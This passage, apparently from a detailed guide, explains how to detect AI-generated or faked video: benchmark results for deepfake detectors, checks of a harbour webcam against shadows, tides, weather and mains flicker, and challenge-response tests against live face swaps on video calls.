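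Liu and colleagues cropped the edges of 30% of the RPG clips before showing them to viewers, because the most visible mistakes in generated video are often in the background, such as distorted objects or bystanders. Looking at the people behind the speaker may therefore help someone check a suspicious stream, but it won't help with a face swap, which keeps the real background.

The advice about smooth movement no longer works well. D3 is essentially a precise version of it, and D3 flagged 44% of the real clips in RPG. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a detector called D3 had an average AUC of 0.35 on closed generators. If this is the same D3, the generated videos usually fluctuated more than the real ones. It may not be, because the older score that Liang and colleagues give for comparison matches a different detector of that name in Ma and colleagues' tests. But Gemini's results also count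 against the advice, since it was less likely to flag fakes with smoother motion.

Changes over time are a more promising clue. Liang and colleagues scored each fake for several kinds of quality and compared each generator's higher- and lower-scoring clips. Gemini was 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to flag a clip in which the people, objects and background stayed consistent. The picture's sharpness and attractiveness made no clear difference. Viewers can look for inconsistencies by picking one object, such as a bag or a sign, and watching whether it keeps its shape when something passes in front of it.

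Low resolution is a poor clue that a video is fake, because so many real cameras have it. In SAFE, the wildlife-camera clips that detectors handled best had about 250,000 pixels per frame, far fewer than most of the fakes. A blurred picture makes other clues harder to find, as the results for halved resolution show, so it should lower a viewer's confidence in any judgment that the video is real or fake.

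Like smeared fingers on a face swap, any of these mistakes is much stronger evidence that a feed is fake than the absence of mistakes is that it's real. That absence will become weaker evidence as generators improve, because fewer fakes will contain an obvious mistake.

### Where software can still help

The best argument for passive detection is that some detectors recognise fakes from generators that were not in their training data. One SAFE team trained its detector on fakes from Wan2.2 alone and had an AUC of 0.88 across the contest's 13 generators. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a detector called Effort, trained only on Open-Sora fakes, had an average AUC of 0.94 on 11 closed generators. The second result may overstate how well Effort detects fakes, because many of the fakes were demonstrations and user-shared clips, while the real videos came from a separate collection. Differences in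 subject or resolution could have helped Effort tell them apart.

Several SAFE teams used a training method that avoids this problem. Most generators contain an encoder, which compresses a picture, and a decoder, which expands it again. The teams passed real videos through both. The resulting copy shows the same scene as the original but carries some of the generator's traces, so a detector trained on both versions has to rely on those traces to tell them apart.

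Liu and colleagues suggest training detectors on video that has already been through several platforms. This should help with one or two compressions, but it is doubtful that it will help with many, because a detector can only learn to use the traces that compression leaves behind. WaveRep's developers designed it to withstand H.264 compression, but it failed within five re-encodings. The SAFE winner used a related training technique, and its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.75 after a single H.264 compression.

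Another suggestion is to combine detectors that fail in different ways. At a 1% false-positive rate, WaveRep caught 14.1% of the RPG fakes and Skyra-RL caught 11.4%. A platform that flagged every clip flagged by either detector would catch at most 25.5% of the fakes and wrongly flag up to 2% of real clips. Software that weighed the two scores together might do better. Ivy-xDetector could also help, because it was unusually good at spotting real clips with altered lighting, which most other detectors missed.

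A platform can also use these tools better than a viewer can. It receives the sender's stream before it compresses the video again and before anyone reposts it, so more of the traces should survive. Some detectors need so little computing power that a platform could run them on every stream. It could then send the most suspicious streams to a human reviewer, or ask the broadcaster to do something on camera, without removing anything automatically. A careful faker can defeat some of these checks by re-encoding the video several times before sending it, but many of the scammers described earlier were careless, so a filter would probably still catch some of them.

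All these benchmarks use short clips, which makes it harder to judge how well such a filter would work on live streams. SAFE clips typically last 5 to 10 seconds, and RA-Bench's fakes 2 to 8. Ma and colleagues gave their detectors eight frames, which cover little more than the first second of a typical video.

There is slight evidence that longer generated video could be easier for some detectors to identify. WaveRep and D3 both did worst on fakes from the generator in RPG that extended real clips, but GenD, which judges each frame separately, did better on those fakes than on others. Liu and colleagues suggest that drifting textures and objects may have given the longer videos away. These were still only clips, and a system built to run for hours might drift differently.

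RPG, RA-Bench and SAFE also removed the sound. This makes it easier to compare detectors that examine pictures, but it leaves out the clue that exposed many of the false Ukraine videos.

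## Checking a public webcam against the place it claims to show

A fixed webcam gives outsiders more to check than a short clip does. It is supposed to show a particular place live, so anyone can look up that place's streets, tides, weather and daylight and compare them with the feed, without the owner's help.

In an invented example, a channel streams "Polmarrow Harbour LIVE", supposedly from Cornwall in south-west England, at 50 degrees north. On 22 September a viewer records it from 15:45 to 16:45. The picture shows a quay with a 10-metre mast, some moored boats, a headland and the sky. The stream runs at 30 frames a second and has no sound.

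### Looking for a loop

Software can find repeated footage that an inattentive viewer would miss. It usually starts by hashing each frame, or reducing it to a short code. A simple hash shrinks the frame to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the others. Frames that look alike get codes that differ in only a few of their 64 digits, even after compression.

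This method fails on a fixed camera because the quay and the headland fill most of every frame, making all the codes nearly the same, and every moment seems to repeat every other. So the software has to remove the fixed background. It can take each pixel's median brightness over several minutes, which gives a picture of the harbour without its moving parts. Subtracting that picture from every frame leaves the waves, gulls, clouds and traffic.

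The next step is to compare the feed with itself at growing delays. If r(t) is what remains of the frame at time t,

similarity at delay d = average correlation between r(t) and r(t + d)

In live footage of the sea, the similarity soon falls towards zero because the same pattern of waves doesn't come back. If the footage is a 20-minute loop, the similarity jumps to nearly 1 at a delay of 1,200 seconds and again at 2,400.

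A faker can blur this peak by playing several clips in random order, so the delay between repeats keeps changing. Comparing every frame with every other frame still finds the repeats. At one frame a second, an hour of video has 3,600 frames and about 6.5 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare quickly.

Long, Basharat and Hoogs (2018), in *A Coarse-to-fine Deep Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Frame Duplication Detection*, built a search of this kind with neural networks. Their software summarises overlapping stretches of 64 frames, picks out stretches with similar summaries and then compares those frame by frame. On a grid of the distances between frames, a repeated stretch appears as a line parallel to the diagonal. The score for the whole video is

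score = −(smallest distance) / (frames repeated × gap between the copies)

and a score nearer zero is more suspicious. The gap is in the formula because neighbouring frames look alike in any video, whereas frames ten minutes apart shouldn't. The software beat four earlier methods on two collections of videos. In one, the researchers had reinserted stretches of half a second to ten seconds into footage from fixed cameras and phones. The videos in the other lasted three minutes at most, so how well it would do on days of webcam footage is unknown.

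A genuine live feed can contain repeats. A lighthouse flashes at regular intervals, and a poor connection can show the same second twice. *Forensic Video Analytic Software* (2024) describes a program that raised an alarm when footage of a passing red truck was repeated. A real truck can also pass twice, so the viewer should check whether the clouds and shadows match too. An object can also recur in AI-generated video that isn't looped. German fact-checkers noticed an ambulance driving through the frame twice in the same position in an AI-generated video of a bombed airport, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, a digest from a network of European broadcasters.

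The Polmarrow recording contains no repeats. That rules out a loop shorter than about 55 minutes, because detecting a match takes a few minutes of repeated footage. A day-long loop would go undetected unless the viewer also recorded the same hour the next day.

### Looking for older copies

Reverse image search looks for online copies of a still. Tuquero (2026) recommends it for war footage in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, and gives the example of an explosion that X users linked to Iran. The explosion happened at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, in 2015.

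A search may return only a near-match. When Eurovision News Spotlight searched for stills from a video that supposedly showed a bombardment of Israel in June 2025, most of the results were recent copies of the same video. One was a CNN page about the 2003 Iraq war whose video player didn't work. Using that page as a lead, the fact-checker searched news archives by hand and found the same buildings and night-time lighting in footage of Baghdad.

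A fixed camera shows the same view for years, so a reverse image search could turn up an old still of Polmarrow's quay even if the feed is genuine. An old still is strong evidence of a fake only if something that moves, such as a gull in mid-air, is also the same. Finding no match is weak evidence that the feed is genuine, because most webcam footage is never published as stills, and a faker can crop or mirror the rest to avoid a match.

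The viewer may learn more from the channel's history. An analyst told Tuquero that some accounts change identity to suit the latest crisis, much as the hijacked gaming channel became "Tesla". The operator's website may also link to the feed, or show the same view at a different moment. Webcam directories are less helpful because, as *On Localizing a Camera from a Single Image* (2020) notes, lists of public outdoor cameras don't give their precise positions.

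The Polmarrow channel has had the same name for eight months, which makes a recent hijacking less likely. The harbour office's website doesn't mention the channel, and these two checks establish little else about the feed.

### Matching the view to a map

Signs are the easiest thing to check because a viewer can look for the same shop on a street map. Tuquero adds that signs in AI-generated pictures may name places that don't exist. Viewers can also compare fixed structures with photographs. In a video that supposedly showed Iran sinking the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, the lines on the deck didn't match those in photographs of the real ship.

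A viewer can often work out where the camera stands. If a lamp post in the picture is directly in front of a church tower, the camera must be somewhere on the line that runs through both on a map. Another pair of objects gives another line, and the camera is where the two lines cross. Street-level photographs are an imperfect reference for the rest of the view, because webcams are often mounted much higher. Satellite images partly make up for this, and *Computer Vision for Multimedia Geolocation in Human Trafficking Investigation* (2024) reviews software that matches them to pictures taken from the ground.

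At Polmarrow the lines cross on the roof of a boat shop and the headland has the right outline, so the feed shows the right harbour. But a recording made from that roof would also pass these checks, as would a video generated from a real still, which is how the generators in the RA-Bench tests started. Recent changes to the scene also help date the picture. If scaffolding went up on the church last week, a live feed should show it.

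### Shadows

The sun's position depends only on the place, date and time, and free programs calculate it. On level ground,

shadow length = height of object ÷ tan(elevation of the sun)

At 15:45 the sun over Polmarrow is 30 degrees above the horizon, so the 10-metre mast should cast a shadow of 10 ÷ tan 30° = 17.3 metres. By 16:45 the sun is down to about 22 degrees, and the shadow should be 24.4 metres long and have swung about 14 degrees towards the east. The ratio of shadow to mast should rise from 1.73 to 2.44 whatever the mast's height, so the viewer doesn't need to know it.

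Bellingcat, which investigates using publicly available material, describes in *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) how to measure the ratio between an object's height and its shadow's length from a picture. The ground has to be flat, the lens mustn't distort much, and the object and its shadow have to be roughly at right angles to the camera. In a test photograph from Jerusalem, the method gave 09:37, while the camera recorded 09:43. For a video of an airstrike in Yemen, it gave 16:14, which Bellingcat was confident was accurate only to within 15 minutes either way. The same shadow length occurs in both the morning and the afternoon, so the shadow's direction matters too.

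A single shadow narrows the camera's location only to a ring on the Earth's surface, because the sun is 30 degrees up at every point about 6,700 kilometres from where it is directly overhead. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder*, a free program, draws this ring on a world map from the ratio, date and time, with a 20% band around it to allow for measuring errors. Bellingcat suggests using it to exclude places. A second shadow measured an hour later gives a different ring, which crosses the first at only two points. On this date those are Polmarrow and a patch of open ocean at 50 degrees south, where the shadows would point south instead of north.

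Li, Qu and colleagues (2018) automated the comparison in *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection*. Their program estimated the sun's position from one upright object and its shadow, allowing for camera tilt, and compared it with the sun's position at the claimed time and place. On about 200 photographs from 16 cities, it caught 91.5% of the false claims and wrongly rejected 7.5% of the true ones. It tolerated a 5-degree error in the sun's elevation. At Polmarrow the sun takes nearly 40 minutes to sink that far, so footage half an hour old could pass.

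The mast's shadow at Polmarrow grows from about 1.7 to 2.4 times the mast's height. A June recording played at the same time of day would show a shadow of only about 8 metres at 15:45, so the shadow's length rules out footage from most of the year. It doesn't rule out footage from the day before, when the shadow was only about 25 centimetres shorter, or from late March, when the sun follows nearly the same path. AI-generated video can also pass this check if its maker works out where the shadows should fall.

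### Tides, weather and traffic

The tide can distinguish between days when the sun's position can't, because high water comes about 50 minutes later each day. Suppose the tide at Polmarrow has a range of 4 metres and is halfway down during the recording. The water should then fall by about a metre in the hour, which the viewer can measure against the rungs of a ladder on the quay. If the feed were showing footage from the same time the day before, the water would be about 80 centimetres too low.

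The times of high water repeat roughly every two weeks, but two weeks ago the mast's shadow at 15:45 was about 14 metres long instead of 17.3. A faker using old footage therefore needs a recording from one of the few days when both the sun and the tide matched.

Weather records narrow it further, especially if the weather changes during the recording. A weather station 6 kilometres from Polmarrow logs a shower from 16:05 to 16:15, and in the feed the quay turns dark and wet at about 16:10. Archived footage is very unlikely to match the shadows, the tide and the timing of the rain all at once. Without a change like this the evidence is much weaker, because dry afternoons look alike. Showers are also local, so a dry quay would have been only weak evidence that the feed was fake.

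A ferry's actual arrival time is a better check on a harbour webcam than its timetable, because footage from the day before could match the same timetable. If a ferry due at 16:20 arrives at 16:27, a live feed should show it arriving at 16:27. Ship-tracking websites publish arrival times based on signals that vessels broadcast, but tracking sites can mislead. In June 2025, people shared screenshots from the flight tracker Flightradar24 that seemed to show cargo planes over Iran. The company told France 24 that the icons were only estimates of where the planes should have been heading, according to Eurovision News Spotlight.

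The best check is a second camera run by someone else. A sailing club across the water from Polmarrow has one. At 16:32 it shows a red dinghy going round a buoy, and the harbour feed shows the same dinghy making the same turn 25 seconds later. Ordinary delays commonly cause a gap of that size between streams. The match rules out a recording of any age, unless both feeds are fake. Tuquero recommends a similar test for dramatic events, since people would have filmed a ship burning in a busy harbour from more than one angle.

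### Finding a camera from its daylight

The checks so far start from a claimed location. Researchers have also tried to locate cameras without a claimed location or any landmarks.

In *Geolocating Static Cameras* (2007), Jacobs, Satkin and colleagues analyzed a year of images from 538 fixed cameras in the United States. They used principal component analysis to reduce each camera's images to three curves that describe how the picture changes over time. One curve usually jumps at dawn and dusk. The others tend to follow the sun across the sky, and cloud flattens them. For every point in satellite images taken at the same times, the researchers then calculated how closely a combination of the three curves could reproduce that point's changes in brightness. They took the point with the closest fit as the camera's estimated location.

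Jacobs and colleagues tried this on cameras around Maryland and Pennsylvania. Most of the estimates were within 50 miles of the camera's true location, and the average error was 44.6 miles, or 23.8 miles without the eight worst cases. They also located 403 cameras by comparing each one with all the others over a single week and averaging the positions of the three that changed most similarly. The average error with this second method was 91.3 miles, though it was smaller where other cameras were nearby.

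*Webcam Geo-localization using Aggregate Light Levels*, by Jacobs, Miskell and Pless, estimates a webcam's location from only the average brightness of its images. Brightness is fairly steady during the day and at night, but changes sharply at dawn and dusk, when the sun is about 6 degrees below the horizon. The midpoint between dawn and dusk depends on longitude, and the length of the day depends on latitude and season. With a year of images, the method placed half of 633 cameras around the world within 100 kilometres of their true locations and three-quarters within about 200. Using more than 90 days of images improved the results only slightly.

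These methods could show that a camera said to be in Cornwall is really in Portugal, but not that it is in the next harbour along the coast. They also assume that the camera stays still. *Toward fully automatic geo-location and geo-orientation of static outdoor cameras* (Jacobs, Roman and Pless, 2008) describes a way to detect that someone has moved the camera, even from images taken half an hour apart.

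Accurate times matter even more. If a feed runs ten minutes late, dawn and dusk appear ten minutes late, and at Polmarrow's latitude the estimated location moves about 180 kilometres west. About a quarter of genuine cameras had larger errors, so the method can't reliably expose the delay. A faker who replays each day exactly 24 hours later would pass the brightness test almost perfectly. The satellite method has a better chance of catching this, because yesterday's clouds were in different places.

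Changing daylight is poor evidence that a camera is live. *Automated Discovery of Real-Time Network Camera Data From Heterogeneous Web Pages* (2021) describes software that searches the web for live cameras partly by comparing frames taken 12 hours apart, to capture the change from day to night. This is a sensible way to separate webcams from advertisements and logos, but a day-long loop of recorded video would also pass the test.

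### Flicker from the mains

An investigator can date a picture taken after dark from the electric lamps lighting it. The electric network frequency, or ENF, is the frequency of the mains current, nominally 50 hertz (cycles a second) in Europe and 60 in the United States. The actual frequency drifts as the load on the grid changes. Garg, Varna and Wu (2011), in *"Seeing" ENF*, explain that it typically varies between 49.90 and 50.10 hertz in Europe, and that the drift is the same across the whole grid. A log of the frequency at any wall socket therefore records the same pattern that lamps hundreds of miles away on that grid followed.

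The current reverses direction twice in each cycle, and a lamp brightens each time it flows, so a lamp on a 50-hertz grid flickers 100 times a second. A camera that takes 30 frames a second is too slow to follow this and records a slower, false rhythm, in the way that wheels in films sometimes seem to turn slowly. The rule is

apparent flicker = |lamp flicker − k × frame rate|

where k is the whole number that gives the smallest answer. Here that is 100 − 3 × 30 = 10 hertz. If the grid drops to 49.95 hertz, the lamps drop to 99.9 and the recorded flicker to 9.9. Software measures this second by second and slides the resulting curve along the grid's log until the two match.

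The method has trouble at some frame rates. At 25 frames a second, a light that flickers 100 times a second looks steady, because it completes exactly four flickers between frames (100 − 4 × 25 = 0). Most modern cameras have a rolling shutter, which helps because each row of the picture samples the light at a slightly different moment, so a single frame contains hundreds of samples. Some samples are still missing because the camera pauses between frames.

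Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2019), in *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal in Digital Videos*, looked for the flicker of mains lighting in 160 two-minute clips, half of them filmed under such lighting. Their software measured the flicker in several motionless patches of the picture and checked whether the measurements matched. The best version had an AUC of 0.973.

Finding the time of a recording is harder. Vatansever, Dirik and Memon compared videos with a log of the power grid's frequency in *Analysis of Rolling Shutter Effect on ENF based Video Forensics* (2019). The table shows their best method, which tries to fill in the samples lost between frames.

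| Videos | Right | Wrong | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 originals of a plain wall | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 48 compressed copies of them, some from YouTube | 70.8% | 2.1% | 27.1% |
| 24 originals with movement, indoors and outdoors | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Compression mostly left the software unable to decide, while movement also produced wrong answers. The table has no row for compressed video with movement, which is what a public webcam provides. *"Seeing" Electric Network Frequency from Events* (2023) describes a still camera facing a white wall as the ideal, and a harbour scene is very different.

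Wyton and Rehman (2026) show in *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* that generated video can also appear to have mains flicker. Among 804 real and generated clips with a measurable flicker, its strength separated the two groups about as well as guessing (AUC 0.509). The apparent grid frequency came from the frame rate, because any small change in brightness from frame to frame also leaves traces at multiples of that rate. At 25 frames a second, one multiple is 100 hertz, the frequency at which lights flicker on a 50-hertz grid. At 24 frames a second, one multiple is 120 hertz, which matches a 60-hertz grid. All 100 clips from a generator that runs at 25 frames a second therefore seemed to come from a 50-hertz grid, and all 100 from Kling, which runs at 24, seemed to come from a 60-hertz one.

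So only a match with the grid's frequency log counts as evidence. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, tested this matching on sound, where mains hum carries the same drift. They could place a recording to within about a second in a 24-hour log, but only 38% of the recordings had a usable signal. They also report that two AI recreations of a scene from a 50-hertz country flickered as if on a 60-hertz grid. This is weak evidence because, according to another of their results, a video at 24 or 30 frames per second would show the same effect.

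The log of mains frequency may not be available. Public logs exist for Britain and continental Europe, but access to American ones is restricted and China doesn't publish any. Many cameras also have an anti-flicker setting, and *Electric Network Frequency Optical Sensing Devices* (2023) used recordings made with it turned off. A faker can also record the mains at home and add the matching flicker to a false video, an attack that Wyton and Rehman leave out of their study. Lamps that carry a secret code would be harder to imitate.

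At Polmarrow the test gives no result, because the recording is from a bright afternoon and has no sound. The viewer could try again when the quay lamps come on.

### Delayed feeds and generators

The sailing club's camera settled the question at Polmarrow, but most webcams don't have another camera nearby to compare them with. The table shows how three better fakes would do on each check. "Passes" means the check would not expose the fake.

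| Check | Yesterday's video at the same clock time | True feed, ten minutes late | Generator given today's weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats within an hour | Passes | Passes | Usually passes |
| Reverse image search | Usually passes | Passes | Usually passes |
| Buildings and terrain | Passes | Passes | Passes if it starts from a real still |
| Shadows | Passes | Passes | Passes if given the sun's position |
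| Tide | Fails | Passes | Passes if given the tide table |
| Weather records | Fails if the weather has changed | Usually passes | Passes |
| Ferry's actual arrival | Usually fails | Fails | Fails unless given the ship's position |
| Independent second camera | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Mains flicker after dark, if readable | Fails | Fails | Fails unless the faker adds it |

The delayed feed is hard to catch because it shows real events at the right place, only ten minutes late. In that time the mast's shadow changes by only about 6% and the water level by about 17 centimetres, and waves and measuring errors can hide both changes. Only an event that the viewer can time to within a few minutes exposes the delay. The delay is harmless to someone admiring the view, but it matters to someone checking whether a ship has left. Ten minutes is also long enough for an operator to cut something out.

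Shadows and tides are useful for detecting old recordings, because the faker can't change what the camera recorded. They are much less useful for detecting generated video, because anyone can calculate them in advance and generate matching images. To detect generated video, the viewer needs events that nobody could have predicted, such as the dinghy's turn or a ferry arriving seven minutes late. The faker could in principle supply these to the generator as they happen, but would have to watch the harbour to do it, and using a real webcam would then be easier. The generator would also have to keep every window and mooring the same for days, which no system described earlier has managed.

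All of these checks can miss a change to a small part of a live picture. If software removed one ship from the Polmarrow feed, the shadows, the tide, the shower and the dinghy would still be right. The viewer would notice only by looking for that ship on the other camera.

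## Tests that make the person on camera respond

The dinghy at Polmarrow was strong evidence because nobody could have planned for it. On a video call, a checker can prompt an event like that instead of waiting for one. In an interactive test, also called challenge-response, the checker asks the person on camera to do something unpredictable, or causes an unpredictable change around them, and looks for the right response in the video.

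An old recording fails these tests because it can't respond to a new request. A live face swap is harder to catch because the false face copies the impostor's movements. *DF-Captcha* (2022) therefore proposed asking for actions that are easy for a person but hard for the software to draw, such as turning the head to a steep angle, pressing on the nose or turning all the way around.

### How a test runs

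Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, built a test that runs in a web browser. The caller first holds still for two seconds. The program then repeats these steps for several actions:

1. It picks an action at random and shows the instruction on screen. The caller may have to turn or lean the head, smile, cover an eye, or do two things at once, such as covering the mouth while turning left.
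2. It starts a timer. A caller who runs out of time fails.
3. It tracks 468 points on the face and 21 on each hand to check that the caller really does the action.
4. Meanwhile, a passive detector scores the frames for signs of a synthetic face.

The timer and the tracking are meant to detect recordings, while the passive detector is meant to detect live face swaps. A good action helps the passive detector by causing more visible errors in the swapped face. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) suggests asking callers to turn their head or blink at random moments. Either request would expose a recording, but a blink probably reveals little about a face swap, because face swaps are built to copy expressions.

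*Gotcha* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) explains how particular actions disrupt particular parts of a face-swapping program. The program tracks the face by finding landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, so covering the eyes makes tracking less reliable. The landmarks also carry little information about the skin between them, so the program tends to miss the dent a finger makes in a cheek. Another part of the program matches the false face's colour to the skin around it. If the program mistakes a surgical mask for skin, it spreads the wrong colour across the face.

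A swap also does badly on views that were rare in its training data. Mittal and colleagues trained four versions of one model, each on videos of a person moving their head in a single direction (left, right, up or down), and a fifth on all four directions. The first four worked well only near the direction they were trained on, while the fifth worked well in every direction. An impostor with a few frontal photographs of a bank manager should therefore have more trouble faking a head turn than one with hours of footage of a celebrity.

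### Which actions damage the picture

Mittal and colleagues filmed 47 people sitting normally and doing eight actions. They then used three programs to make each person impersonate the others, producing about 55,800 fakes from 409 genuine videos. The programs worked from the recordings, so this did not test live calls.

Forty-three viewers, who had first passed a short test on spotting flaws, judged a sample of 150 videos. The researchers chose impostors who resembled their targets and left out the weakest of the three programs because it failed most of the actions. The viewers' scores separated fakes from genuine videos with an AUC of 0.886. Asking for an action raised suspicion scores by 25% for fakes made with DeepFaceLab, which produced more natural-looking fakes than the other remaining program. It also raised scores by 12% for genuine videos, presumably because people look a little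 odd when they press on their own faces. Flashing a light at the face led viewers to mistake some genuine videos for fakes and some fakes for genuine videos.

The researchers also trained software to score the damage. The table shows the difference between the scores of fake and genuine videos, averaged over the three programs.

| Action | Difference from genuine video |
|---|---|
| Wearing a face mask | 30.5% |
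| Pressing or stretching the face by hand | 22.9% |
| Moving the head | 19.1% |
| Flashing a light at the face | 18.1% |
| Sticking out the tongue | 16.3% |
| Covering the face with a hand | 15.1% |
| Changing expression | 14.9% |
| No action | 12.7% |
| Wearing sunglasses | 11.9% |

Covering and deforming the face worked best, but only with some kinds of covering. A face mask disrupted the fakes most, a hand added little, and sunglasses worked slightly less well than no action at all. In some fakes the sunglasses never appeared, so the software gave a good score to an ordinary, uncovered face. A person on the call would notice the missing sunglasses straight away, but software needs a separate check that the action happened, like the tracking in Firc and colleagues' system.

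The ranking is also rough, because the spread in results for pressing on the face was almost as large as their average. Overall, the scoring software had an AUC of 0.732, well below the viewers' 0.886.

### Live sessions with newer tools

Firc and colleagues tested their system in 108 live sessions. Six volunteers each recorded six sessions as themselves and 12 as impostors, half with the program DeepFaceLive and half with FaceFusion. A virtual camera passed the swapped face to the browser. The passive detector's training data included no fakes made by either program.

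The detector's scores separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 while the callers held still. Averaging the scores over all the actions in a session raised the AUC to 0.988, and averaging over only the first five actions gave 0.987.

The actions may not deserve all the credit for this. The table shows the AUC when the detector judged one action at a time.

| What the caller did | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
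|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No single kind of action reached 0.95, so much of the rise to 0.988 must come from averaging several stretches of video. The still period was a single two-second stretch, and a fairer comparison would have had the callers sit still for as long as the actions took. The actions probably help, since a turned head gives the detector a new view and a longer still period mostly wouldn't, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

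FaceFusion was harder to detect when the person covered part of their face (AUC 0.840) than when they held still (0.910). FaceFusion has an optional mask that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them out of the swap, so the viewer sees the impostor's real hand. The mask is a likely explanation, but Firc and colleagues didn't test FaceFusion with it switched off. Of the eight comparisons with holding still, this was the only one whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If the comparisons were independent and no action had any effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one such result (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%).

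### Slow answers

A caller's response time is also evidence, because a face swap takes time to process each frame. The median response time was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. Average response time alone separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732.

Response time was a better signal when callers covered part of the face, with an AUC of 0.800. FaceFusion's images were hardest to tell from real ones during this action, but its users were also noticeably slow to complete it. A system that checks both the image and the response time could therefore still use this action.

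One slow answer is only weak evidence of a fake feed. Face-swapping software and a virtual camera add delay, but a faster computer would shorten that delay. A genuine caller may also answer slowly because of a poor connection or a need to read the instruction twice. Each service would have to measure how long its own genuine callers take before setting a sensible time limit.

### What six people can show

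All six volunteers took longer to respond as impostors than as themselves. If face swapping made no difference to response time, the chance of all six differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. Six people are therefore enough to suggest that these two programs slow callers down. The improvement in AUC also remained when the researchers left out each volunteer in turn, with AUC staying between 0.983 and 0.998.

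Six people are far too few to establish an error rate for the public. The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, giving a BPCER of 11.1%. Even if each genuine session had come from a different person, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The six participants were all from one broad ethnic group and sat in diffuse daylight, 50 to 70 centimetres from the camera.

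Firc and colleagues also left out every session in which the caller ran out of time, and they didn't count them. A real service would have to treat those callers as failures or let them try again, so its rejection rate could be higher.

An 11.1% rejection rate would be a serious problem for routine use. If one caller in a thousand were an impostor, the system would reject about 114 genuine callers for every impostor it caught. Using the test only on calls that are already suspicious, such as those with an unexpected request to transfer money, and following a failure with another check makes more sense.

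### Light from the screen

Asking a finance director to cover their nose is awkward, so some researchers have tried changing something around the caller, who then has little or nothing to do.

During a video call, the screen usually lights the person's face. In *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination* (2022), Gerstner and Farid vary the screen's light during the call and measure whether the face changes with it. A real face brightens and changes colour in step with the screen, but a swapped face may not, because the software has to redraw the lighting.

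The test works only if the screen visibly changes the light on the face. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026) describes a spying technique that relies on the same effect to work out what people in a meeting are doing on their computers. A second changing light, such as another screen, made the technique much less accurate, and so did a skin-smoothing filter. An honest caller who has the television on or uses a beauty filter might fail the lighting test for the same reasons.

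Flashing screens are also unpleasant to look at. *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination* (Choi, 2024) uses ordinary screen content instead of a special pattern. Each person first watches videos in front of a webcam for about half an hour so the software can learn how screen light looks on their face. An employer could arrange this for its staff, but the method is no use for a call from a stranger.

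Newer face swaps may also weaken the lighting test. StreamingSwap, described earlier, follows the speaker's lighting fairly closely. But it lags by nearly two seconds, so a checker who changed the light at random moments might notice the face responding late.

### Reflections in the eye

Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing*, looked at the eyes because they were concerned that room light and makeup could spoil measurements of light on the skin. The front of the eye acts as a small curved mirror, so if the checker shares a screen showing a bold shape, a real caller's eyes should reflect that shape.

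Guo and colleagues' software finds the iris, turns the reflection into pure black and white, and compares it with copies of the shape at several sizes. They tested it on two real users on Zoom and on fakes made by two programs. The software could match the shape in the real eyes, but the fake eyes had almost no correlation with it. Room lighting made little difference. With only two users, they could report correlations but not a detection rate.

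The main difficulty is the size of the reflection. For a shape of height *h* at distance *d*, an eyeball of radius *r* and a lens of focal length *f*, they estimate

height of reflection on the sensor = *h* × *r* × *f* / (*d* × (*d* − *f*))

For a shape 14.5 centimetres high, a caller 30 centimetres away, an eyeball radius of 1.25 centimetres and a camera focal length of 0.5 centimetres, the reflection is about 0.01 centimetres high on the sensor, or 16 pixels on the example webcam. But 30 centimetres is uncomfortably close to a laptop. At 60 centimetres, the same formula gives only 4 pixels, too few to recognise most shapes. Even that figure is probably too high, because a convex mirror forms an image about half as large as the formula assumes.

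An impostor who expects the test could copy the shape from their own screen into the false eyes. Guo and colleagues suggest more complex random patterns, such as the written date and time of the meeting. But the date and time are easy to predict, and 16 pixels are too few to show much writing. A random choice among a few bold shapes, changed several times without warning, seems more practical.

### Shaking the phone

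*Shaking the Fake* (Xie and Luo, 2024) describes SFake, a system that switches the vibration motor in the caller's phone on and off in a random pattern. The phone moves only about 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, but too fast for the camera to refocus, so edges in the picture become slightly softer. A face-swapping program draws a new face from the blurred one and doesn't reproduce such small changes in sharpness.

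SFake measures the sharpness of a few small patches of the face in every frame. It avoids the eyes and eyebrows, which move on their own. If the phone buzzes for half of each second, a real face filmed at 30 frames a second should blur and sharpen once every 30 frames. SFake filters out changes at other rates, such as from someone opening the curtains, and a small neural network tests whether the remaining changes fit the pattern.

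Xie and Luo recorded 15 people on eight phone models and made fakes from the recordings with five programs. SFake was at least 95.2% accurate against each program. In these recordings, the phone was on a stand 20 centimetres from the face, the camera was at 2x zoom, and each clip lasted four seconds. SFake needs video of at least 1920 by 1080 pixels, because shrinking the picture blurs it more than the vibration does.

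When people held the phone, as most do, accuracy fell to 58%. Making SFake track the face brought accuracy back up to 92%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from ten 40-second recordings.

An attacker whose computer imitates a phone is a harder problem. The computer would receive the command to vibrate, which contains the secret pattern. After swapping the face, the attacker could blur the whole picture in time with that pattern. Xie and Luo did not test this.

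### Where the caller looks

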